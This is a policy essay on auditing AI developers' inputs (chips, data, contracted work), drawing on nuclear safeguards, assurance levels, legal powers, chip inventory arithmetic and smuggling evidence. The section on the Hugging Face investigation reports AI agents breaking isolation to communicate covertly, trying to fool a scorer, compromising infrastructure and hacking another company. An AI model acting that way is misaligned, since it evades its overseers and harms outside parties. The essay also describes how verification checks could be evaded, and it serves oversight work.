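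Panda and McKeon also argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, though technology has limited it too, and they expect the same for AI. They advise preparing the technical work before a political opening appears and taking definitions seriously, however tedious. The history of safeguards supports them on definitions, since one clause about "composition and purity" kept most of the world's uranium mines out of the accounts for decades.

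Daley, in a 2026 article for War on the Rocks, worries about what verifiers learn by accident. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to police a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Seismology could not settle the number, because it depended on how much uncertainty each government would accept. Inspections were also opportunities to spy. The eventual treaty did not ban underground tests.

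Daley thinks this problem is worse in AI because improvements build on each other. Better analysis helps a monitor detect a forbidden training run, but it also lets the monitor infer more from harmless records. A series of simple attestations about chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records that seem safe to share today may reveal more when next year's models are used to analyse them. Daley proposes "filterability", which means that the monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and disclosed. He calls the nuclear analogy "methodological, not strategic", and considers it conjecture that filtering could work against a hostile state.

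Managed access has allowed nuclear inspectors into commercially sensitive places, and it is the obvious precedent for auditing AI developers. But as Daley points out, shrouding doesn't solve every problem. A covered machine stays hidden, but an auditor who has copied a log can analyse it repeatedly. This problem is easier to handle in a commercial audit than in a treaty between the United States and China, because the auditor can work on the developer's premises and leave the logs there. INFCIRC/153 already lets a state ask the IAEA to examine particularly sensitive design information on the state's own premises, without taking it away.

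Baker finds no known major failure of safeguards under comprehensive agreements combined with Additional Protocols. The weaker system before them failed several times, although in every case someone discovered the weapons programme, or the state abandoned it, before it had produced a weapon. This record is encouraging, but it can't include failures that nobody has discovered. States also choose whether to accept a protocol, and those with something to hide have good reason to refuse, so some of the success probably comes from which states signed up. Voluntary audits of AI developers will have the same selection effect.

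Baker's more practical finding is that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. Safeguards on states' nuclear programmes began with research reactors and only later covered every nuclear facility in a state. When Iraq's programme came to light, an inspectorate already existed, with trained staff and agreements it could add to. Baker concludes that AI verification should begin with an incomplete system that has the authority to close its gaps quickly once the political will exists. A first audit of an AI developer can reasonably leave out subcontractors, as long as the contract lets the auditor add them later without renegotiating.

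## Choosing what to cover and securing the right to see it

Even if a first audit is incomplete, what it leaves out should be chosen carefully. Before the audit begins, the developer and the verifier have to agree which inputs it covers and what the verifier may see. Both are much easier to settle at the start, because a developer has little reason to widen the terms once the verifier has found something embarrassing.

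### What makes an input worth covering

Nuclear inspectors can keep close accounts of plutonium because it is scarce, countable, durable and impossible to copy. Of the three main AI inputs, only chips come close to having all four properties. Very few factories can make advanced chips, each chip has a serial number, and chips stay in service for years. Developers also can't copy them, so one that secretly passes 5,000 chips to someone else has 5,000 fewer to show inspectors.

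Data is nearly the opposite of chips. A verifier can count files or tokens, but the count reveals little about their contents. Web text is abundant, but a publisher's archive or a set of problems written by working chemists may be rare. Anyone with the right password can delete a dataset in seconds. Copying it, unlike passing on chips, leaves no gap in an inventory.

Contracted work is hard to audit for another reason. Timesheets and invoices make the hours countable, and some specialists are scarce, but once the work is done, what it leaves is a file of answers or grades. An auditor who arrives a year later can examine only that data and whatever records the staffing firm kept. Anyone who wants to know who did the work has to ask early or require the firm to keep its records.

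The number of suppliers matters too. Suppose five developers all rent from the same three cloud companies, and each also buys data from forty vendors that serve nobody else. Three agreements with the cloud companies would help with all five audits, while covering the data vendors would require 200. A shared supplier also makes a new check possible. The cloud company's total capacity should equal what it kept for itself plus what its customers say they rented, so if a customer declares too little, the sum will fall short of the total.

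Coverage should therefore start with inputs that a few suppliers sell to many buyers, which for now are chips and cloud computing. It should also extend to small suppliers, since a developer with something to hide would buy from one outside the audit. Large suppliers are also the most able to refuse an audit.

### A goal quantity for chips

The verifier next has to decide how much of an input can go missing before it matters. This is the goal quantity, the smallest amount whose loss or concealment the verifier aims to detect. For plutonium the IAEA plans around 8 kilograms, roughly what a bomb takes. Physics supplies no such number for chips, so the verifier has to begin with an amount of computation that it would worry about and work backwards:

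chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. Nvidia's H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so at 40% utilisation it does about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so one chip performs about 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in that time. A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations therefore needs about 3,200 chips to finish in ninety days.

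These figures are illustrative, and the answer moves a great deal with the assumptions. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup>, according to the summary in PRIA's *FRONTIER Act*. Holding the 40% and the 90 days fixed gives:

| Speed of one chip | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>27</sup> operations |
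|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> per second | 3,200 chips | 32,000 chips | 320,000 chips |
| 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> per second | 1,300 chips | 13,000 chips | 130,000 chips |
| 10<sup>16</sup> per second | 320 chips | 3,200 chips | 32,000 chips |

If a contract specifies "3,200 chips" and is never revised, then once chips become ten times faster, the verifier will overlook runs ten times larger than intended. It makes more sense to state the goal in operations and recalculate the number of chips for each new generation. Chips also run faster on less precise numbers (an H100 is roughly twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit), so the verifier should assume the fastest format in which the developer could plausibly train.

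Counting chips makes sense when looking for hidden ones, but it can mislead badly when declared chips do undeclared work. A developer with a million chips of the slowest kind in the table could use them all to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about seven hours. It could also do this with 3,200 chips, about 0.3% of the fleet, over three months, and a large fleet could easily have more than that idle or under repair. Both come to about 290,000 chip-days, so anyone accounting for declared computing power has to track chip-days.

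Time also limits how far apart inspections can be. The IAEA pairs its quantities with deadlines, and aims to detect within about a month the diversion of material that is nearly ready for use in a bomb. A verifier that wants to find a 90-day training run before it ends has to look more often than every 90 days. The FRONTIER Act would require assessments of the largest developers at least every six months, so two such runs could start and finish between assessments.

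The goal quantity also determines which evidence is useful. A goal of 32,000 is well above the 10,000 H100s' worth of computing power that outsiders can detect, provided the developer keeps the chips in one building. A goal of 3,200 is below that level, so a verifier that cares about 10<sup>25</sup> operations can't rely on satellites or electricity demand and will depend on the records of whoever sold or hosted the chips.

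A threshold by size would work poorly for data. Anthropic declared more than 10 trillion tokens of text for Claude Opus 5. If an auditor ignored anything below 1% of that, the developer could leave out 100 billion tokens, which is about a million books at 100,000 tokens each. A few thousand examples of how to make a pathogen would fall far below the threshold. It is better to define coverage by kind, for instance by including every dataset from a paid vendor, however small, and every dataset about a subject on a list of dangerous subjects. For contracted work, an auditor could set a spending threshold and then add any firm whose workers wrote safety tests or graded dangerous answers, however little it was paid.

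### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 are the most developed attempt to grade how much an auditor needs to see. They range from AAL-1, in which a small team tests one system for a few weeks, to AAL-4, in which several independent teams watch the company continuously and assume that it may be trying to deceive them. The levels cover a company's safety and security as a whole, so the table lists only what they would give an auditor of chips and data. Each level adds to the access of the one before, and the readiness dates are forecasts made in January.

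| Level | Access to chips and data | Estimated cost | Readiness | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Signed statements about how training was done | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable already | Undisclosed training runs; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Compute allocation records; samples of training logs; subsets of training data | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Problems in whatever nobody sampled; undisclosed runs; sophisticated fraud |
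| AAL-3, high | Detailed logs and compute accounting, with cryptographic evidence of their origin; the training data | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, if investment begins soon | Compromised monitoring; collusion among several parties; compromised hardware supply chains |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs; hardware attestation; short-notice visits; destructive tests of sample chips | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, if investment begins soon | Wholly new ways to evade; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

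Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

An audit at AAL-1 reveals next to nothing about inputs, because the auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor could check a company's declarations against other evidence. Auditors there assume that the areas they sample are representative, which is safe only if they choose the areas themselves. A contractual promise of "subsets of training data" therefore loses most of its value if the contract doesn't say who selects them.

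The gap at AAL-3 is especially relevant to a supply chain. At this level, an auditor can conclude that no undisclosed run above an agreed size took place, because the logs account for all the computing power. But if someone altered the chips or servers before delivery so that they under-report their work, the logs would still look complete and the conclusion would be wrong. Only AAL-4 deals with this, by having technicians take sample chips apart to look for tampering.

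None of the levels gives the auditor access to a supplier's books, and Brundage and colleagues' list of more than thirty kinds of access has no separate entry for supplier records. The nearest is "external inquiries", which they describe as asking outside parties to clarify "the existence and extent of engagement". Financial auditors similarly write to a company's bank to confirm a balance. An auditor could ask a cloud host how many chips the developer rented between two dates, and ask a data vendor what it delivered. This would be much better than reading the developer's copy of the invoice. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their list is incomplete, so anyone who adapts it for a supply-chain audit should add and define an entry for supplier records.

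### Who has to agree

A developer can give an auditor access to its own premises, staff and records, and to the data it made itself, without asking anyone. But commercial contracts usually have confidentiality clauses, so the developer may need a data vendor's permission even to show the auditor their contract. A publisher's licence may let the developer train on a text but forbid it to pass copies to anyone else. Cloud hosts and staffing firms can also refuse to show their own records.

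A developer can ask for these permissions when it signs or renews a contract, along with a flow-down clause that binds the supplier's own suppliers. Adding them to an existing contract is harder. Anthropic has committed itself to Amazon through 2036, so an auditor would have to wait ten years for that contract to expire. A developer in this position has to persuade the supplier to sign an amendment, and has the most bargaining power when it wants to buy more.

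The rest requires a law, including any power to compel a supplier that refuses. A verifier needs legal grounds to read users' private conversations, even if the developer is willing to share them. Governments hold the customs and tax records that could show whether a list of purchases is complete.

When a company withholds access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as standards for financial audits provide. But in a supply chain, a developer may truthfully say that its vendor won't allow access. Treating the developer as though it were hiding something would then be unfair, yet the auditor still hasn't seen the evidence. A financial auditor in that position qualifies the opinion, stating which part of the accounts it could not examine, and an AI auditor can do the same without accusing anyone.

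### Secrets, privacy and export controls

Developers and suppliers have some good reasons to be reluctant to give auditors access. The mixture of data used to train a model is a trade secret, and the list of vendors and their prices may be too. Training data can contain personal information that privacy law protects. Export controls may restrict which foreign nationals can see certain technical information, so what auditors can read may depend on their nationality. Brundage and colleagues also mention the worry that auditors who work for several AI companies at once may pass information from one to another. This is a drawback of the shared-supplier check, because the person who adds up the cloud company's customers would see all of them.

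In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) mapped such risks with support from Google, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They sort access into six types, including access to training data and to compute infrastructure, and rate each against seven dangers, such as theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after the audit ends. They then assign protective measures to the developer, the evaluator or both. Their general principles, that each person should get the least access the task requires and that this access should expire, transfer easily to inputs. But they were writing about evaluators and developers, and in a supply-chain audit the confidential information often belongs to a third company that may not trust either of them.

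Other industries have long dealt with this problem. When one company considers buying another, it often uses a "clean room", an isolated physical or digital space where analysts can study confidential records, and a "clean team", whose members take no part in decisions where that knowledge would give them an unfair advantage. A clean room would suit a cloud host that is willing to prove how many chips a customer rented but doesn't want that customer to see its other business. The clean team would read the host's inventory and report only the number of chips the customer rented.

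Reading on site, where the auditor takes away notes but no files, is simpler still and cheap. But the auditor depends on the host for tools and time, and may struggle to recheck a finding after leaving.

One technical alternative is OpenMined's PySyft software, which lets two parties run an evaluation without either seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it with protected enclaves on H100 chips, but as of January 2026 only for small systems that were not in production.

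An auditor can sometimes accept less of one thing in exchange for more of another. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured such trades for tests of models in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far each could see into the target model, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. When the auditor had to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups of people, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access. Deeper access was decisive in another task, in which a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had asked about.

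These were simulations, most of them on small classifiers, and the trade-offs may not apply to invoices and inventories. Still, the second result suggests that when the audited party may have doctored the evidence, more evidence from the same source is a poor substitute for checking where it came from. For example, extra invoices from the developer's ledger can't replace written confirmation from the seller.

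### What the law provides

The EU has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish the training-data summary and keep technical documentation that covers the type and provenance of their training data, how they obtained and selected it, and the computing resources used for training. The European Commission can demand this documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, appoint independent experts to help, and ask for access, including to the source code. It has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

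These provisions are addressed to the developer, so a data vendor or staffing firm does not owe the Commission an answer under them merely because a developer bought from it. The word "provenance" gives the Commission good grounds to ask the developer how a vendor got its data, but the developer can pass on only what the vendor has told it.

American law gives outsiders less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report certain incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has similar aims. Neither requires a developer to let an auditor see its chips or data. California's reporting duty is also narrow. It covers "critical safety incidents", which Goyal and colleagues describe as limited to death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The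 law did not require a report when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company in July 2026.

The FRONTIER Act would go further. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), a Commerce Department official would license "independent verification organizations", and every very large developer would have to retain one. PRIA's summary sets the threshold for "very large" at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending on AI. Verifiers would get timely access to unredacted materials, a big advance on anything in current US law. The developer would have 14 days to respond to an assessment, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. However, neither summary mentions a right to question suppliers or see their records, so a verifier would presumably still depend on what the developer holds.

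The bill is also some way from becoming law. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the audit requirement without endorsing the whole bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the sponsors were rewriting the bill by late November. Unlike the July version, a new outline would let stricter state laws remain in force, but the full text was not yet public.

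The wider legislative package could even reduce disclosure. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the original draft would, for three years, override state laws on how developers build models. Trahan's office said the affected laws include California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House accord at the end of September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Asked whether it was binding, President Trump called it "morally binding". Under the full text, which the newsletter thezvi printed, each company is to partner with an independent auditor or evaluator who assesses whether its "controls, monitoring, and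 detection are operating as intended". The text has no term on access to chips, training data or suppliers.

That omission is more striking because the attendees included several companies whose records an auditor would most want. Nvidia sells chips to much of the industry, and Google and SpaceX both supply computing power to Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft, which also rent capacity to Anthropic, attended but do not appear to have signed.

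On 3 December the companies each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each will also aim to have a board committee review its compliance by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. In practice, the contracts between these six companies and their auditors will determine what the auditors may see. A company that is willing to include its inputs can write them into its contract now, without a new law.

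Without such terms, outsiders have only what developers choose to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers compile from 100 indicators, gives a rough measure of how much companies disclose. In the December 2025 edition, the average company scored about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though the researchers had revised the indicators in between. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, so a company can publish a great deal if it wants to, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

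### How terms shaped the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. OpenAI then let outsiders investigate, which led to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and answered seven agreed questions.

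They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had discovered a way to communicate, and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer.

Two upstream inputs helped cause this. The impossible tasks came from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability whose developers had not meant to include any. The agents communicated through Artifactory, a program for distributing software packages that OpenAI used internally and that, as METR understands it, is not explicitly designed to keep users from communicating with one another. An audit of OpenAI's practice tasks and outside software might have caught either problem beforehand, though neither ExploitGym nor Artifactory looks alarming in an inventory.

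The terms left out large parts of what happened. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers concentrated on its last week, but the agents had been breaking into systems for two months, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The terms also excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Redwood Research adds that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its planned fixes was excluded too. The lack of any reported failure in those safeguards is therefore no evidence that they worked.

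The investigators also could not query the main model involved, as Goyal and colleagues note. METR had earlier argued that outside experts should be able to run the models and analyse the training data after a serious incident, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. With that access, investigators could find out whether something in training had taught the agents to behave this way. Instead, they worked mainly from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work. They could describe how the agents reasoned in July but were poorly placed to explain where the behaviour came from.

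The researchers also had little time, with only two days on site originally planned. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put the datasets together, so OpenAI invited them back for two more days. In their second, they noted that the transcripts were incomplete, and OpenAI gave them a fuller set and another two days. They didn't learn until the third visit that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the message board, was usually the name of an agent that organised much of the activity. Until then they had thought it was a stage of a project. If OpenAI had held them to the first two days, they would probably have published that mistake.

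There were so many long transcripts that the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI models, which they describe as often unreliable. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told a reporter that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' own reasoning. The work also used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided for free. That amount is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit, and an auditor who had to pay for the credits might well have read less.

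OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It limited quotations from the agents' private reasoning to thirty, compared with over a hundred in the confidential version. This seems to have done little damage. According to a note at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text indicates otherwise. Such a statement places almost no burden on the developer, and any auditor who accepts redactions should insist on the right to make one.

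METR took no payment beyond the credits and praised OpenAI for sharing so much. It also admits that, while drafting, the researchers knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. This affected some of their judgement calls, although they stand by their conclusions. No clause in the agreement could remove that concern, but an auditor with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

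## Accounting for chips from factory to data centre

An auditor with the right to see chip records still has to find out who keeps them. A dozen companies may handle a chip before it is used to train a model, and each records something different.

### Who holds which record

A company such as Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon designs the chip and pays others to make it. TSMC prints the circuits onto round silicon wafers and cuts these into individual dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies the dies with data, and TSMC joins dies and memory into a single package. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* estimates how much of the world's supply of dies, memory and packaging these four designers use each quarter. Epoch AI says all three have been scarce since 2023 and calls them the main bottlenecks in chip production.

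Contract manufacturers then mount the packages in servers, which a server maker or distributor sells to a developer or, more often, to a cloud host.

| Step | Who does it | Records they hold | Can the developer get them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | Orders, chip identities, first buyers | Usually, for its own purchases |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Wafers processed, share of dies that work | No |
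| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks shipped to each buyer | No |
| Packaging | Mostly TSMC | Finished packages and scrap | No |
| Server assembly | Contract manufacturers, server makers | Which chip went into which server | Yes, for servers it buys |
| Resale | Distributors | Invoices, shipping papers, export licences | Only from its own seller |
| Data centre | The developer or a cloud host | Asset register, repairs, power use | If it owns the site; otherwise the host decides |

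A developer that buys servers can show an auditor the invoice, the delivery note and a list of serial numbers. But it has no contract with TSMC or the memory makers, so it can't require them to share their records. A developer that rents servers may not know the serial numbers of the chips it is using, and the host may replace a broken chip without telling anyone.

Wafer counts are a poor measure of chip output because some dies on every wafer don't work. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers with room for 60 large dies on each. If 70% of the dies work, the factory makes 420,000 chips, and if 75% work, it makes 450,000. An error of five percentage points in the share of working dies could therefore hide 30,000 chips. Finished packages are easier to count, and memory shipments provide a second estimate from companies independent of TSMC. If each package needs eight memory stacks, a designer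 that received 3.2 million stacks can't have made more than 400,000 packages.

These factory records matter most to a government or an international inspectorate that wants to know how many chips exist. An auditor of one developer can mostly skip them. It needs the designer's list of chips sold to that developer, its affiliates and its hosts.

Comparing records is a weaker check on Amazon's own chips. Amazon designs the Trainium chips that Anthropic uses, owns them and runs the building they are in, so an auditor who compares the designer's, buyer's and host's records is only comparing Amazon's records with each other. With an Nvidia chip in an Amazon building, at least two companies would have to make the same false statement to mislead the auditor.

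### Balancing the inventory

Auditors can borrow the arithmetic that nuclear inspectors use for plutonium. Suppose a developer starts the year with 100,000 chips. It receives 40,000, ships 5,000 to another company and retires 3,000:

100,000 + 40,000 − 5,000 − 3,000 = 132,000

The auditors count 131,400, which leaves 600 chips to explain.

A nuclear plant always has some discrepancy, because scales and chemical tests are imprecise. Chips come in whole numbers, so somebody should be able to account for every one of the 600. The explanation may well be dull:

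- The supplier sent the invoice in December and the chips in January.
- Broken chips went back to the manufacturer, and the replacements haven't arrived.
- Technicians threw out dead boards without logging them.
- Two departments counted differently. Some packages contain two large dies, and one department may have entered them as two chips.

Or it may be worrying. Someone may have stolen the chips, sold them to a buyer who couldn't get an export licence, or moved them to a building that isn't on the declaration. The chips may also never have existed, and the invoice may have disguised some other payment.

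Serial numbers help to tell these apart. If all 600 missing chips came in the same delivery, the auditor should start with the delivery note and the shipping company. If they are spread across forty deliveries and several years, breakdowns are more likely, and the manufacturer can confirm which ones it received for repair.

Chips that have left the inventory need checking too. A developer that wanted a secret cluster could write off 3,000 working chips as scrap, and the chip count would still balance. The auditor should ask for a recycler's certificate with serial numbers and, better still, watch some of the destruction. For the 5,000 chips shipped elsewhere, the recipient should confirm that they arrived.

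A loss of 600 chips is well below a goal quantity of 3,200, but a developer that loses 600 every quarter will pass 3,200 in the sixth. Carrying an unexplained difference forward is therefore safer than disregarding it each time because it is small.

The accounts also balance if the seller ships chips straight to an undeclared building, because those chips appear in neither the developer's receipts nor the count. Auditors might find them in the seller's records.

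### How many chips to check

Auditors don't have to read every serial number. The IAEA plans its checks of countable items with this formula:

*n* = *N*(1 − β<sup>1/*d*</sup>)

- *N* is the number of chips on the declared list.
- *d* is the number of missing or fake chips that the auditor wants to be able to detect.
- β is the chance, which the auditor accepts, that the sample contains none of them. For a 95% chance of detection, β is 0.05.
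- *n* is the number of chips to check.

If the auditor checks *n* chips out of *N*, any particular bad chip goes unchecked with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, and all *d* bad chips go unchecked with probability about (1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>*d*</sup>. Setting that equal to β and solving for *n* gives the formula.

For a 95% chance of detection among 100,000 declared chips, an auditor needs about 100 checks if 3,000 chips are missing or fake, about 1,000 if 300 are, and about 9,500 if 30 are. The workload therefore depends heavily on the goal quantity: a goal of 3,200 chips takes one auditor a day or two, while a goal of 30 means checking almost a tenth of the fleet.

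The same 3,200 chips are harder to find in a bigger fleet. In a fleet of a million, the auditor needs about 940 checks.

The formula holds only if every check works. If the auditor reads only the sticker on the outside of a server, a dummy board might pass half the time, so the sample would have to be twice as large. Checking all eight chips in a server doesn't help much if the developer removed whole servers. The auditor would still need to open about 100 servers, and might as well check one chip in each.

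The auditor also has to choose the sample and keep it secret until the visit. If the auditor visits site A on Monday and site B on Thursday, a developer could move the same chips from one to the other, so the auditor should count the chips at both sites on the same day or seal site A before visiting site B.

However large it is, the sample tests only the declared stock and says nothing about chips that the developer holds elsewhere.

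### Showing where a chip is

The simplest way to check where chips are is to visit the data centre. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors count the chips there and put up security cameras to make sure none leave. Inspectors could start doing this immediately if the owner let them in. Scher and Thiergart wrote about governments that distrust each other, but they expect many of the same mechanisms to work within one country.

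Cameras and seals help keep a count of chips valid between inspections. A seal is a tag that nobody can open and reclose without leaving a trace, so an inspector who finds it intact knows that the rack still holds what it held on the last visit. But technicians would have to break a rack's seal to replace a faulty chip. While training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, Meta had 148 interruptions from faulty chips in 54 days. At that rate, technicians would break seals nearly three times a day, so it makes more sense to seal the exits and storerooms and point cameras at the loading dock.

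Chips can also report on themselves, which is called attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip and keeps a matching public key. A verifier sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the verifier uses the public key to check the signature. Because the number is new each time, a recording of an earlier reply won't work. A valid signature proves that something holding that chip's key is answering, but doesn't show where that device is.

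Timing can supply a rough location. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond (a thousandth of a second). A "landmark server" at a known place sends the random number and times the reply. The signal has to go there and back, so the distance *D* to the chip can't be more than:

*D* ≤ *ct*/2

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time for the round trip. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which would bring the limit down to 1,000 kilometres, but a cautious verifier allows for a faster link, such as microwave.

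The owner can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look nearer. Passing the message through a computer beside the landmark doesn't help the owner, because the chip still has to sign it. A slow reply proves little, since the network may have been busy. Each extra millisecond the chip spends signing also adds 150 kilometres to the limit. Using several landmarks narrows the area, but the method is much better at identifying a country than a building. An auditor couldn't use it to determine which of two data centres in northern Virginia a chip was in.

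Scher and Thiergart regard theft of the secret key as the main security problem. Someone who extracts the key can put it in an ordinary computer near the landmark, which would then answer correctly and on time while the chip runs in another country.

The cost of each method matters as much as its accuracy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compares several methods that the US government or private companies could introduce within about a year. The table combines her comparison with Scher and Thiergart's and adds seals and cameras.

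| Method | Cost | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site count | High, because it takes many staff | Now, if the owner gives access | Chips can move after the visit |
| Seals and cameras | Moderate | Now | Repairs break seals; covers only the places watched |
| Live video tour directed by the auditor | Lower than a visit | Within about a year | Staging, or video made with AI |
| Signal delay with attestation | Relatively low | Within about a year for exports | Stolen keys; chips in transit or storage |

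Avellar is more confident about signal delay than Scher and Thiergart, who think it probably needs chips that are harder to tamper with. They have different cheaters in mind. Avellar thinks a check is useful if it makes smuggling more expensive, even if someone can evade it. Scher and Thiergart were planning for a government with a large budget and excellent engineers. A cooperating developer is closer to Avellar's case, since a developer that lets auditors into its buildings is unlikely to pay a laboratory to extract keys from its chips.

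Avellar suggests measuring signal delay continuously and following up any anomaly with a video tour or a visit. That seems right for an auditor too, because the delay check can cover every connected chip for little money, while people visit the ones that stop responding.

### Do the declared chips account for the work?

Compute accounting compares what a developer's chips could have done with what the developer says they did. It mostly helps find undeclared work on declared chips, but it can also suggest that there are more chips than the developer declared.

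A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a language model by multiplying its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens it trained on, then by six. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that comes to 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. An H100 chip at 40% utilisation performs about 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in ninety days, so the developer would have needed about 14,500 chips to finish training in that time. If it declared only 10,000 and said that training took ninety days, the auditor would have reason to ask about the discrepancy.

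There may be an innocent explanation, since the same 10,000 chips could have done the work at 58% utilisation, or at a lower rate if they used less precise arithmetic. The training logs should show which. If the logs show 40% utilisation without the less precise arithmetic, about a third of the work happened somewhere else. The rule of thumb also leaves out failed runs, experiments and reinforcement learning, so developers need more chips than it suggests.

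*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses hardware that could report how much computing power a job used without revealing the developer's secrets. Such hardware would spare the auditor much of this estimating.

Even with perfect logs, comparing the declared work with the declared chips can prove that undeclared chips exist but can't rule them out. If the work is more than the declared chips could have done, there must be others. But the comparison would miss a hidden cluster that trained a hidden model, because it includes neither the cluster's chips nor its work.

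### The evidence on smuggling

Smuggling cases show that chip records usually fail at resale. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, described the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a third country, often Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China. By the time anyone asks, the company has disappeared, so the seller's record of its first customer is accurate but of little use to an investigator.

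Grunewald has seen shipments ranging from a handful of chips to 10,000 that went straight into data centre racks. A single delivery of 10,000 chips is three times the goal quantity.

*Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, gives the best-known total for advanced AI chips smuggled to China in 2024, which is 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion. That total matches the central estimate in a 2025 report that Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote for the Center for a New American Security. They had to work from indirect evidence, and their range ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, so the central estimate is little more than an informed guess.

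Other evidence is firmer but covers less. The *Financial Times* used sales contracts and company filings to trace $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips that reached China within three months in 2025. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports a statement by Senator Mike Rounds's office that at least eight Chinese networks had each made deals worth more than $100 million. These charges are not convictions, and the senator was promoting a bill, but court cases and contracts involve particular shipments that can be checked. They include only the smugglers who got caught or talked to a journalist, so the true total is presumably larger.

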